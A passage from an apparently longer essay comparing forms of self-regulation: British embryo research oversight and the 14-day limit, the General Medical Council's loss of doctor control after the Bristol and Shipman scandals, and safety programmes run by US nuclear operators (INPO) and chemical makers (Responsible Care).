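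The authority fits the definition of self-regulation, since practitioners had set it up and no public body could overrule it. Unlike the Asilomar arrangements, it gave outsiders a share in each decision. It also operated under the obvious threat of a ban, which the Commons had just backed by more than three to one. Other self-regulating bodies have also been strictest under that kind of pressure.

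### The campaign and the 1990 vote

Braude's group became the Progress Campaign for Research into Human Reproduction, set up to supply MPs with scientific advice. In December 1986 the government consulted the public on a statutory licensing authority, and 70% of the responses supported one along the lines Warnock had recommended. That figure has the same weakness as the questionnaires in "GM Nation?", because people chose whether to respond. A policy paper followed in 1987. At the end of 1988 the voluntary body renamed itself the Interim Licensing Authority, showing that its sponsors expected Parliament to replace it.

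*The Embryo Research Debate* (Mulkay 1997), the main study of the parliamentary struggle, describes how close embryo research came to a ban. Ministers refused to take sides, and Mulkay reports that they justified their caution by appealing to neutrality and consensus, saying they had to wait for MPs to resolve their differences. The delay gave the voluntary authority five years to build a record before the decisive vote.

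It also gave the researchers time to produce a result. In April 1990, days before that vote, a team at Hammersmith Hospital in London announced the first pregnancies after genetic testing of embryos. The team removed a cell from each embryo to determine the embryo's sex, so that couples at risk of passing on a disease that affects boys could have a daughter. Braude called the case "overwhelming and hard to vote against", because the technique plainly depended on research.

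The House of Lords had already supported research in February, by 234 votes to 80. On 23 April the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow it on embryos up to 14 days old. Mulkay found that the research lobby had won over a substantial number of MPs who had firmly opposed it at first. Mobilising other MPs seems to have mattered even more, since over 250 more voted than in 1985. The research side had 298 more votes and the restrictive side had 45 fewer. There had also been a general election between the two votes, so many of the MPs voting were different.

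The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, which became law in November 1990, made it a crime to create or use an embryo outside the body without a licence. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) took over licensing the following year. The law barred doctors and embryo researchers from chairing the HFEA and kept them in a minority among its members, long before the doctors' own regulator had as many lay members as medical ones. Lay members still outnumbered professional members by six to four at one meeting in 2018, according to HFEA's *Minutes of Authority meeting 24 January 2018* (2018).

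The lawyer Jonathan Montgomery, in *Rights, Restraints and Pragmatism*, called the Act the first attempt in English law at a comprehensive framework for making medical science "democratically accountable". The Act changed less for researchers, who had been working with inspections, licences and a 14-day limit since 1985. The field was also small enough to supervise. In the early 1990s, by Mulkay's count, Britain had 17 places conducting embryo research and 68 clinics offering IVF or related treatments.

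### Why voluntary control led to accepted law

Lay membership is the explanation closest to the concerns of science and technology studies. In *Designs on Nature* (2005), which compares British, German and American policy on biotechnology, Sheila Jasanoff argues that the British tend to trust experienced people with a record of public service. Warnock and Donaldson both fit this description. Jasanoff also stresses the 14-day line, which separated permitted from forbidden research at a point officials could defend as natural.

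However, these two features were probably not enough to win acceptance. The committee had a mixed membership and proposed a clear line, yet the Commons voted for Powell's bill seven months after it reported. According to Braude, the parliamentary debate of 1988 was still extremely polarised, even though a lay person had chaired the voluntary authority for more than three years. The American report of 1979 proposed the same number of days, and it did not produce a settlement either.

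The differences between 1985 and 1990 were the campaign and the prospect of treatment. Mulkay credits the researchers' victory to a combination of many causes, and he titles his chapter on it "The triumph of hope over fear". Unlike the first GM crops, embryo research had easily recognisable beneficiaries. An MP in 1990 could meet constituents who had had children through IVF or who hoped to avoid passing on a fatal disease. That year, 1,443 British women gave birth with the help of these techniques.

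Turney, who reviewed Mulkay's book for *Times Higher Education*, criticised its complete reliance on newspapers, official reports and transcripts of debates. These documents record the reasons MPs gave in public, which may not have been their real reasons. They are also better evidence about Parliament than about the wider public.

The scientists' attitude to legislation also mattered. American biologists lobbied hard against Kennedy's proposed commission, while British scientists asked for a regulator with legal power over them. As the historian of medicine Duncan Wilson describes in *The Making of British Bioethics* (2014), Margaret Thatcher's governments wanted the professions to answer to outsiders, and some scientists came to see external oversight as protection for their work. They had an obvious motive, since the likely alternative was a ban. Still, an undecided MP could vote in 1990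 for both research and strict control of it, which would have been impossible if the scientists had insisted on governing themselves.

Lobbying and new treatments seem to best explain the change in votes. Lay control, legal force and a limit that anyone could check more likely explain why the settlement lasted, because they remained after the campaign ended. It also helped that opponents could try to amend the law through Parliament, whereas nobody outside molecular biology had a vote on the Asilomar rules.

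### Were the opponents heard or outvoted?

The voluntary authority and many researchers called the embryo in its first 14 days a "pre-embryo". McLaren and others defended the distinction on the grounds that most of the early cells never become part of the fetus. Opponents thought the word was meant to make experiments sound harmless. *Politicizing Science*, in the conservative religious magazine *First Things*, calls the strategy a "simple rhetorical pretense—that a human embryo isn't really an embryo". David Davies, a member of the Warnock committee and former editor of *Nature* who was not an opponent of research, also objected. He wrote to the journal in 1986 accusing supporters of manipulating words to polarise an ethical discussion.

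Davies had a good point. The biology behind the term was accurate, but researchers had managed without it until they needed to defend their work. It is uncertain how much the term influenced the outcome. Parliament did not adopt it, and the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* refers throughout to embryos.

First Things also accuses the researchers of agreeing to give up only what they could not yet do. The history largely supports this. Until recently, nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for 14 days, so for three decades the limit prevented almost no research. The fact that it lasted is therefore weaker evidence of scientific restraint than its admirers often suppose. The other restrictions did constrain researchers, who needed a licence for every project and faced prosecution without one.

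The most serious objection is that the committee declined to say when life begins. For someone who believes that an embryo is a person, every other question depends on that one, so a committee that sets it aside has already rejected that person's view. Adding more lay members would not change this. The three members who opposed all research were able to publish their dissent, but a 14-day limit could not serve as a compromise with them because it still allowed some embryo research.

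Even so, these opponents were treated very differently from the critics of Asilomar. They gave evidence, had allies on the committee, won one vote in the Commons and lost another, which was a free vote. Afterwards, some may have accepted Parliament's right to decide while still thinking the decision wicked, and others may just have given up. No survey from the period distinguishes the two groups.

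### Pressure on the limit

Researchers can now culture embryos long enough that the law, rather than technique, makes them stop. In 2024 the HFEA recommended extending the limit to 28 days (PET, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). Supporters expect to learn more about miscarriage and inherited conditions by studying a stage of development that scientists have hardly been able to observe. The recommendation is awkward for those who defended the original limit as a principle, because it came after the limit had begun to restrict research. However, scientists are asking Parliament for permission, as the system requires.

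The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that advises on ethical questions in medicine and biology, has been reviewing the limit since early 2025. Its *Reviewing the 14-day rule* describes conversations with about 200 people from groups that health research often neglects, and a Citizens' Summit of 100 to 110 people chosen to reflect the population. Each summit participant receives £540. Recruiting people this way avoids the main fault of "GM Nation?". According to the oversight group's minutes, the two sets of participants expressed similar values and principles. But the participants do not vote on what should happen to the limit, and the regulator had announced its own preference before they met. The council postponed its final report from summer 2026 to the autumn.

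Any change would need legislation, and in a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026 the minister said there was no time to reform the Act in the current session (Hansard, 2026). Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, suggested a power to extend the limit by statutory instrument, a form of legislation that does not need a full bill. This would be quicker, but part of the limit's value was that scientists and ministers could not easily change it.

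Lord Winston, who led the Hammersmith team in 1990, said in the same debate that the HFEA was "no longer fit for purpose". His complaints were mostly about fertility treatment, including poor data and the large sums that private clinics make. The regulator agrees that commerce has changed its task. According to HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026), a typical clinic in the 1990s belonged to the National Health Service or to its own doctors, whereas patients now pay privately for 73% of treatment and many clinics belong to commercial groups. Parliament designed the system for a field in which few people stood to make much money, and the HFEA can suspend or remove a licence but cannot impose a fine. It also has no authority over purely online fertility services.

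### The voluntary code for embryo models

Scientists grow stem-cell-based embryo models from human stem cells, without egg or sperm, to imitate an early embryo. British law does not currently regulate these models. In 2024 PET and Cambridge Reproduction, a research network at the University of Cambridge, published a voluntary code of practice for this work. Researchers who follow the code must not transfer a model into the womb of a woman or an animal, and should submit their projects to an oversight committee.

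Like the 1985 scheme, the code relies on review by a committee and has no legal force. One of its two sponsors also descends from the lobby that fought for embryo research. But the political setting is different. When the earlier authority began work, Parliament was considering a ban and a statutory replacement for the authority had already been proposed, while the scientists behind the new code face neither.

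The Nuffield Council on Bioethics supports the code as a first step but doubts that voluntary governance can prevent a backlash if, for example, someone made a model that could feel pain. It wants Parliament to state that models are legally distinct from embryos, ban their use for reproduction and create a "regulatory sandbox" in which officials could test flexible rules. Treating the models as embryos would be simpler, but the council says a similar legal interpretation has effectively halted the research in Australia.

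Finding an equivalent of the 14-day limit for stem-cell-based embryo models is difficult. Scientists can start a model at a stage that an embryo would take days to reach, so its age in the dish is a poor guide to its development. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) introduces a proposal by the biologist Naomi Moris and colleagues for an ethical framework based on those features. Judging a model by its features may be fairer than counting days, but it takes an expert, and Warnock had wanted a rule that anyone could check.

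## How British doctors lost control of their own regulation

British embryo researchers asked Parliament for a regulator they would not control. The medical profession already had a statutory regulator, the General Medical Council (GMC), which doctors had run for most of its history. They lost that control in stages between 2002 and 2012. Throughout those years, roughly nine in ten people told pollsters they trusted doctors to tell the truth.

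### The bargain of 1858

Patients usually cannot judge whether a doctor is competent, so someone else has to vouch for the doctor. According to the General Medical Council's own account, the Medical Act of 1858 unified nineteen professional bodies into a single council. The council kept the register of qualified doctors, oversaw their education and could strike them off for misconduct. It is still the only body that can remove or suspend a British doctor's right to practise, as the Gosport Independent Panel's *Appendix 1* notes.

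Scholars call this arrangement the regulatory bargain. The state gave the profession control of its own register, and the profession guaranteed the conduct of its members. Nobody signed such a contract, and *Doctors Behaving Badly*, a legal analysis of the system, calls the idea a "useful fiction". Governments rarely told the GMC how to do its work as long as it kept doctors under control. Unlike the voluntary embryo authority's decisions, the GMC's had legal force. But doctors wrote the standards, investigated the complaints and judged the accused. After a revolt over fees in the early 1970s, they also gained the right to elect a majority of the council.

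Much of the disciplining of doctors took place outside the council. *Policing the profession?* describes "club regulation", in which colleagues dealt with a poor doctor locally and informally, with an emphasis on good relations within the profession. This was inexpensive and discreet, but patients could not tell whether it had worked.

### Heart surgery at Bristol

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, too many babies were dying after heart operations at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. A public inquiry led by Ian Kennedy, a professor of health law, took evidence from 577 witnesses, including 238 parents. The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *Final Report*, published in 2001, estimated that 30 to 35 more children under one died after open-heart surgery there between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical English unit. Some clinicians said their patients had been sicker than average, but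 the inquiry's experts found that this could not explain the difference.

Colleagues had raised concerns as early as 1986. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, wrote to the hospital's chief executive in 1990, then collected figures on the deaths and showed them to a growing number of people. None of them said he was wrong to do so, but they told him to check his data and discuss it with colleagues, including the ones whose work worried him. One of the surgeons, James Wisheart, was also the medical director of the trust that ran the hospital. By 1992 a member and an official of the national group that advised on specialist services also had evidence of the high death rate, but they did not share it with the rest of the group.

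No outside body was checking either. The advisory group thought the health authorities or the Royal College of Surgeons were monitoring the quality of surgery, and the college thought the advisory group or the hospital was doing it. The inquiry concluded that the Bristol clinicians "had no one to satisfy but themselves". Parents saw almost none of the data. This counts against the economists' argument that practitioners are well placed to monitor each other. The Bristol doctors had the necessary knowledge, and some of them used it, but a "club culture" left power with a few people who had reasons not to act.

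In 1998, three years after the operations had ended, the GMC struck off Wisheart and the chief executive, who was also a doctor, and restricted the practice of a second surgeon. In a leading article on the verdicts, the *British Medical Journal* wrote, "All changed, changed utterly".

### The Shipman murders

Harold Shipman was a general practitioner in Hyde, near Manchester, who killed elderly patients with injections of diamorphine, the medical form of heroin. In January 2000 a jury convicted him of 15 murders. A public inquiry under Dame Janet Smith, a senior judge, later found that he had killed more than 200 people over a career of almost three decades.

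In 1976 a court convicted Shipman of forging prescriptions for pethidine, an opioid to which he was addicted, and the GMC let him go on practising with a warning. The Health Foundation, a British charity, links the long silence that followed to people's reverence for doctors and the lack of proper ways to report them. But in March 1998 Linda Reynolds, a doctor at a neighbouring practice, told the coroner that too many of Shipman's patients were dying. The police investigated badly and closed the case, and he killed three more people before his arrest.

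Smith's fifth report, in December 2004, dealt with the regulation of doctors. According to 4NI's *Shipman inquiry recommends changes to GMC*, she accepted that the GMC had held no information that could have exposed the murders. Public Finance's *Physicians regulatory body, heal thyself* (2004) called it ironic that a report prompted by Shipman had so little to do with him. Smith's evidence came from how the GMC had handled complaints about other doctors over 23 years.

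The Health Professions Council's *Report on the 5th Report of the Shipman Inquiry* (2005), another regulator's digest for its own members, records that GMC office staff had closed 65% of the complaints received in 2003. The GMC insisted on the criminal standard of proof out of fairness to doctors. It also chose, trained, guided and could dismiss the panellists who judged cases, and it audited their decisions, so Smith doubted that they would be independent. The Irish Times' *Shipman report criticises UK medical watchdog* quotes her as saying that the GMC had "focused too much on being fair to doctors" and too little on protecting patients. According to The Independent's *Shipman inquiry damns doctors watchdog*, she thought this was partly because many doctors believed the GMC was there to represent them.

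### The reforms

The changes had begun before Smith reported. In 2002 Parliament made protecting the public the GMC's main objective and set up a body that oversaw all the health regulators and could challenge lenient disciplinary decisions in court. The following year the council shrank from 104 members to 35 and gave lay people 40% of the seats, but elected doctors kept a narrow majority. The GMC was also preparing revalidation, a check on every doctor every five years, whether or not anyone had complained.

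Smith wanted to end the elected majority and have an independent body judge the cases the GMC brought. She also criticised the plan for revalidation so severely that ministers suspended it. Sir Liam Donaldson, England's chief medical officer, reviewed the whole system in 2006, and the UK government set out its policy in a white paper in February 2007. In a companion paper, *Learning from tragedy, keeping patients safe*, ministers wrote that they did not want to put obstacles in the way of the vast majority of competent professionals, but they adopted most of what Smith had asked for.

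In 2008 the GMC moved to the civil standard of proof, so a panel could act on an allegation that was more likely than not to be true, where before it had to be sure. In 2009 a new council of 24 took over, with equal numbers of doctors and lay people, and doctors lost their majority. They also lost the right to elect members, because an independent commission appointed the whole council.

The government had also planned a wholly separate body to judge cases, but its successor cancelled it to save money. Instead, in 2012 the GMC set up a tribunal service that runs its own hearings but remains legally part of the council, so the judge is only partly separate from the prosecutor. Revalidation finally began at the end of that year. It relies on annual appraisals and feedback from colleagues and patients. A senior doctor called a Responsible Officer recommends whether each doctor should keep a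 licence.

Doctors still do much of the work of regulating their profession. They hold half the seats on the council, sit on tribunals and carry out the appraisals. But they can no longer outvote everyone else, and the result is closer to co-regulation than to direct state control.

### Why the scandals of the 1990s had this effect

British medicine had kept its privileges through earlier scandals. Dixon-Woods, Yeung and Bosk (2011) give the best-known explanation of why it did not keep them this time, in *Why is UK medicine no longer a self-regulating profession?* In their account, the profession regulated its members mainly through training, shared standards and the good opinion of colleagues, which was enough to keep most doctors practising well.

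But such methods work only on people who care what their colleagues think. They gave the profession no protection against "bad apples", doctors who were unwilling or unable to meet its standards, and the administrative systems of the National Health Service (NHS) were too weak to compensate. Dixon-Woods and colleagues argue that the profession had had this weakness since the nineteenth century. The scandals of the 1990s became decisive because they coincided with social and political conditions that favoured reform. They provoked the government into acting and gave it a justification that the profession could hardly dispute.

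According to *The Moment of Patient Safety*, inquiries from the late 1960s to the early 1980s had exposed appalling care in long-stay hospitals, but the 1990s brought an unusually rapid series of scandals about the safety of clinical treatment. Rodney Ledward, a gynaecologist who reportedly boasted of his speed, performed seven hysterectomies in under four hours. Richard Neale was able to join the British register, which was supposed to keep out unfit doctors, after Canada had struck him off following two patients' deaths. The Labour government elected in 1997 was also willing to extend its oversight of the NHS.

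*The regulation of healthcare professions and support workers in international context* places the height of medical self-regulation in the late 1960s and describes attacks on it from the 1970s onwards, first from the counterculture and later from believers in free markets. *Everyone is entitled to a good doctor* similarly argues that patients' expectations had changed while doctors' attitudes had not. On this view, the scandals only sped up a change that was already under way. The example of the Health Professions Council, which regulated physiotherapists and paramedics among others, supports this reading. By the time Smith reported, the council already had almost equal numbers of professional and lay members and used the civil standard of proof, although it had had no scandal comparable to Shipman's.

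The two accounts are compatible, but neither is easy to test. A convergence of conditions is simple to identify once the reform has happened. "Bad apples" also fits Shipman and Neale much better than Bristol, where the inquiry said its story was "not an account of bad people" and blamed poor organisation and teamwork, so better screening of individuals would not necessarily have saved the children there. The order of events does support a large role for scandal, since the elected majority survived three decades of criticism from intellectuals and politicians but lasted only about four years after Smith's report.

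### Trusted, but no longer in charge

Since 1983 the polling company MORI, now part of Ipsos, has asked British adults whether they generally trust various kinds of people to tell the truth. The figures up to 2007 come from Ipsos' *Most Trusted Profession*, and the later ones come from Ipsos' *Doctors Remain Most Trusted Profession* for 2009, the Law Gazette (2016) and Ipsos' *Veracity Index 2025*.

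| Year | Trust doctors to tell the truth | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 82% | |
| 1993 | 84% | Bristol operations continuing |
| 1997 | 86% | |
| 1999 | 91% | Year after the GMC's Bristol verdicts |
| 2000 | 87% | Shipman convicted in January |
| 2001 | 89% | Bristol inquiry reports |
| 2004 | 92% | Smith's fifth report in December |
| 2007 | 90% | White paper |
| 2009 | 92% | Elected majority ends |
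| 2016 | 91% | |
| 2025 | 85% | |

The scandals barely show up in these numbers. In the Institute for Government's *Why has trust in civil servants gone up?*, one of the pollsters said that medical scandals had had no impact on trust in doctors. Shipman probably doesn't explain the four-point drop in 2000, because trust in teachers fell by the same amount that year and trust in "the ordinary man/woman in the street" fell by eight points. The lower figure for 2025 is hard to interpret because Ipsos has interviewed people by telephone instead of face to face since 2020.

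Trust in doctors to tell the truth is a limited measure of public confidence, since an honest doctor may still be bad at the job. In Ipsos' *Trust In Doctors*, a survey from early 2004, 92% of the public were also satisfied with how doctors did their jobs. Two years later, Pringle (2006), a professor of general practice, wrote in the *British Medical Journal* of a "profound loss" of public confidence in medical regulation and the GMC. He could be right even though trust in doctors was as high as ever, because people may judge a profession and its regulator separately.

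In June 2005, MORI interviewed 2,195 adults for Donaldson's review. Ipsos' *Majority Of Family Doctors And Public Support Doctors' Assessment Every Few Years* reports that 78% rejected the idea that public trust in doctors made regular checks unnecessary, and 93% thought it important to check every doctor's competence every few years. When asked who should do the checking, 52% chose a mixture of doctors and knowledgeable lay people, while 40% chose doctors alone. Among 200 general practitioners, 58% wanted doctors alone to do it.

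So a profession can keep people's trust and still lose their support for policing itself. But the survey does not show that most people wanted to take control away from doctors. Four in ten were content to leave assessment entirely to doctors, and nobody asked who should sit on the GMC. No earlier survey had used the same questions, so opinion may not have changed. About half the public wrongly believed that doctors were already assessed regularly, and another third did not know. Much of the apparent consent to self-regulation before the scandals may therefore have depended on a belief that the system was stricter than it was.

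Politicians held the same combination of views. In a MORI survey of 102 members of Parliament in late 2003, 89% trusted doctors to tell the truth. Less than six years later, Parliament ended doctors' majority on their regulator's council. It probably did so because Bristol and Shipman had persuaded people that the honesty of most doctors gave no protection against the others. With trust in doctors so high, general anger at them cannot explain the decision.

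### Did the reforms work?

Some critics opposed the changes from the start. Spiked's *Policing the medical profession* (2001) argued that the growing number of lay members was in effect ending self-regulation, and that state control would harm patients as well as doctors. Doctors who feel constantly watched may order needless tests to protect themselves, or hide mistakes that others could learn from.

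The case of Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician, gave this argument its strongest support. A jury convicted her of manslaughter after a six-year-old boy died in her care in 2011, on a day when the hospital was short-staffed. The tribunal suspended her for a year. The GMC went to court to have her struck off instead and won in January 2018, but lost on appeal that August. Many doctors concluded that their regulator would punish an individual for a hospital's failings, and worried that their written reflections on mistakes could be used against them. However, their opinion of the GMC recovered fairly quickly, and the case had no measurable effect on defensive practice or professional behaviour.

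Critics can also cite scandals that came to light after the reforms, though these are weaker evidence than they seem. *Healthcare scandals and the failings of doctors* discusses Ian Paterson, a breast surgeon jailed in 2017 after more than 500 women had unnecessary surgery, and Jane Barton, whom investigators linked to the premature deaths of over 450 patients at Gosport War Memorial Hospital. The Gosport deaths happened before 2001, and Paterson stopped operating in 2011, the year before revalidation began. But Paterson did operate for about two years under the new council and the lower standard of proof. The lower standard had no effect because nobody brought him before a panel in time.

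Revalidation might not have caught Shipman either. Many of his patients liked him, and a doctor who hid his crimes carefully could probably pass an appraisal. Smith's proposal to monitor death rates was better suited to finding someone like him, as it would have been at Bristol. Lay members and independent judges make a regulator fairer to patients once a complaint arrives, but they do little to uncover harm that nobody has reported.

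The public now seems more content with the regulator than doctors are. In the GMC's latest survey, 83% of about 2,000 patients and members of the public were confident in the way it regulates doctors, compared with 44% of doctors, up from 33% in 2022. *More than half of doctors lack confidence in GMC* (Pye, 2026) reports that 67% of doctors in training lacked confidence in the GMC. Public approval may not be very strong, because the GMC's *Promoting and maintaining public confidence in the medical profession* found that people base their confidence in doctors mainly on their own treatment and know little about regulation.

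The British Medical Association, which campaigned for a medical regulator in the nineteenth century, now wants to replace the General Medical Council (GMC). Healthcare Management's *BMA calls for new medical regulator* reports that more than 80% of the doctors who answered the association's survey agreed, and over 60% thought the GMC was failing to keep patients safe. Ministers are moving towards more outside supervision. The UK government's *Reforming the General Medical Council legislative framework* (2026) proposes to replace most of the current Medical Act and let the body that oversees the health regulators demand documents from the GMC, with a court order if necessary. The draft would also stop the GMC from requiring doctors to hand over their written reflections in disciplinary cases.

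## Safety programmes run by nuclear operators and chemical makers

The doctors at Bristol who suspected that too many babies were dying had no reliable way to make anyone act. American nuclear utilities had a similar problem in 1979, and partly solved it by creating an organisation to inspect them all and tell their chief executives what was wrong. About ten years later, American chemical makers adopted their own safety programme, but for years its members graded themselves. Each industry was responding to a disaster, and in each industry one company's accident could damage the reputation of all the others.

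### How nuclear operators inspect each other

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a valve that had stuck open, and partly melted. The operators misread what was happening, and nobody had warned them that a valve had stuck open in the same way at an Ohio plant eighteen months earlier. By the end of the year, the utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly to spread such warnings. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the main study of INPO's early years, draws on well over a hundred interviews. Rees describes safety practice before the accident as appalling and presents INPO as a powerful force for change.

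INPO sends teams to watch plants at work. It has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*), so some inspectors have run plants themselves. After each visit, the team goes through its findings with the utility's chief executive. In the 1980s, INPO also gave every plant an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). It did not publish the ratings, but its president showed them to the chief executives at private meetings, so an executive whose plant had scored a 5 had to face peers who knew it.

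Under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents, every reactor operator must contribute if any one of them has a major accident. This gives each operator a financial stake in the safety of all the others, as Reddy points out in a newsletter on insurance and AI. But the Act does little to reward individual care because its rates are essentially flat, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025).

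Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities jointly own to insure their plants, took more interest in individual performance, and by 1984 it was asking to see INPO's evaluation reports as a condition of insurance. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that insurers still use INPO's practices as a reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

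The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and can shut them down, so the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) never had to rely on embarrassment alone to make operators comply. A former NRC official told Camacho that the commission had in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, called INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

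### The shutdown at Peach Bottom

In 1987 the NRC closed Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant that Philadelphia Electric ran in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a confidential letter to a committee of the company's board. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

INPO found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984. A year later it gave the plant a rating of 5, and Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". The rating improved to 4 in the autumn of 1986. The NRC was also unhappy, and its chairman met the chief executive privately that November.

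Late in 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers told management what they saw, and when that had no effect they told the NRC that operators were sleeping on shift. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. Witnesses in the company's own investigation described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

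In its recovery plan, Philadelphia Electric mostly blamed the operators. In August INPO told the board committee that the underlying problem was at headquarters, and in September it lowered the plant's rating to a 5 again. When INPO's team presented its findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him this when the company had just reorganised. The company also refused to let INPO read the interviews from its investigation, and agreed only after Pate insisted.

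In his letter of 11 January 1988, Pate called the affair an embarrassment "to the industry and to the nation". He noted that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs, while the company had apparently held nobody at headquarters to account. He asked the company to send copies to the insurer NEIL, the plant's other utility owners and the heads of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In his covering note, Austin accepted responsibility for senior management but maintained that the letter raised "no new substantive issues". Austin and the chief executive left within months, and the reactors stayed shut until 1989.

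Peach Bottom shows that an industry body can help force out the leaders of one of its members. But INPO's private warnings had failed for more than two years, as had the NRC's. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the plant was closed and earning nothing, and once the insurer and the co-owners were due to read it. Rees later described the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and King and Lenox (2000) use the phrase to explain INPO's success in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. At Peach Bottom the NRC had to act first, and it acted because six contractors had complained.

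### Did American reactors become safer?

American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and have averaged around 90% since the early 2000s, partly because they shut down unexpectedly much less often. None has melted down since 1979. Camacho reports that in 1998 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect and linked its work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. These measure reliability, but they also bear on safety, since many unexpected shutdowns begin with a fault or a mistake.

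INPO probably made plants safer, since its inspectors identified real faults in detail and executives had strong reasons to fix them, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience, either of which could explain some of the improvement. Every American utility with a nuclear plant joined INPO, so researchers have no American nonmembers to compare with the members. INPO also missed some faults. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where the valve had stuck in 1977, discovered that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, which neither INPO's inspectors nor the NRC's had caught.

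### The chemical industry's codes

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A smaller leak the following year at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, made it harder for Americans to think of Bhopal as a foreign problem. Canadian chemical makers had started a programme called Responsible Care in the mid-1980s, and the American industry adopted it at the end of the decade. By 2000 chemical industries in 45 countries had their own versions, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

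In the United States, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), a trade body of about 180 companies, required its members to take part in the programme. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which covered pollution, plant accidents, workers' health, transport, the later use of products, and relations with neighbours.

The codes listed more than 100 management practices but no required results. For example, the pollution code included "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement in very different ways, from redesigning its production to using less paper in its offices.

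Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the report. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did, partly because antitrust law restricts the penalties competitors may agree to impose on each other.

Responsible Care offered neighbours a weak form of participation, which INPO never did. *Policing Pollution* (1994), a study for Australia's Criminology Research Council, lists community involvement in decision-making among the programme's aims. Many plants set up advisory panels of local residents, who met managers to discuss smells, accidents and emergency plans. The panels could question and advise a company, but they could not order it to change anything or rewrite the national codes.

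### Why poor performers may want to join

If outsiders cannot tell how clean each chemical company is and treat membership of a safety programme as a sign of care, the dirtiest companies have the most to gain from joining, because membership makes them look like everyone else. Economists call this adverse selection, a term from insurance, where the people most likely to claim are often the keenest to buy cover. A company may also relax its efforts once it has joined, which is called moral hazard. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds free riding, in which a company benefits from the industry's better reputation without doing any of the work.

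INPO was less vulnerable to adverse selection because every nuclear utility was a member and its ratings distinguished between them. Most chemical companies stayed out of their industry's programme, so researchers had a large group of non-members to study.

King and Lenox used reports from 1987 to 1996 in the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register that Congress created in 1986, after the Bhopal disaster. Plants above a certain size must report their releases of listed chemicals to the register every year. King and Lenox gave more weight to chemicals for which companies had to report smaller spills to the authorities, so one pound of a highly toxic substance could count as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

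They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and branch of the industry. A plant's score was the difference between its actual and predicted emissions, so it scored badly only if it emitted more than plants of similar size and type. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants given more weight.

The results fit adverse selection. Companies that polluted heavily for their size and sector were more likely to belong to the programme in 1990. But so were large companies and those whose names business students recognised in a survey by King and Lenox, so some companies probably joined to protect a valuable reputation. King and Lenox also found no sign that clean companies left or dirty ones rushed to join after 1990.

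Membership did not seem to make companies cut their emissions faster. In King and Lenox's main model, members reduced emissions more slowly than non-members did. When they compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but few companies had changed status, so this was a weak test. Across the industry, toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Non-members cut their emissions faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that non-members may have sped up because the programme drew public attention to them. Members might also have been reporting their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

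### Later estimates of pollution and accidents

Comparing members with non-members would understate the programme's effect if companies that were struggling to cut pollution joined to get advice, and overstate it if companies that were going to cut pollution anyway joined for the credit. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a company joins but have no direct effect on pollution at the plant in question.

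*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working paper by the same economists, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If regulators put pressure on the company over a plant in New Jersey, it may have more reason to join the programme. Its Louisiana plant then becomes a member's plant for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. The economists estimated the effect of membership by comparing plants like this one with similar plants outside the programme. The method fails if a company uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up Louisiana, so they had to assume that such transfers were unimportant.

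They found that, on average, a plant whose owner belonged to Responsible Care released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than an equivalent plant whose owner did not. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so membership offset roughly four years of that decline. The 15.9% figure is probably less exact than it looks. The working paper, which used a smaller sample and measured air pollution relative to plant size, found an increase of 7–9% in some versions of the analysis and no clear difference in others. Neither paper found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

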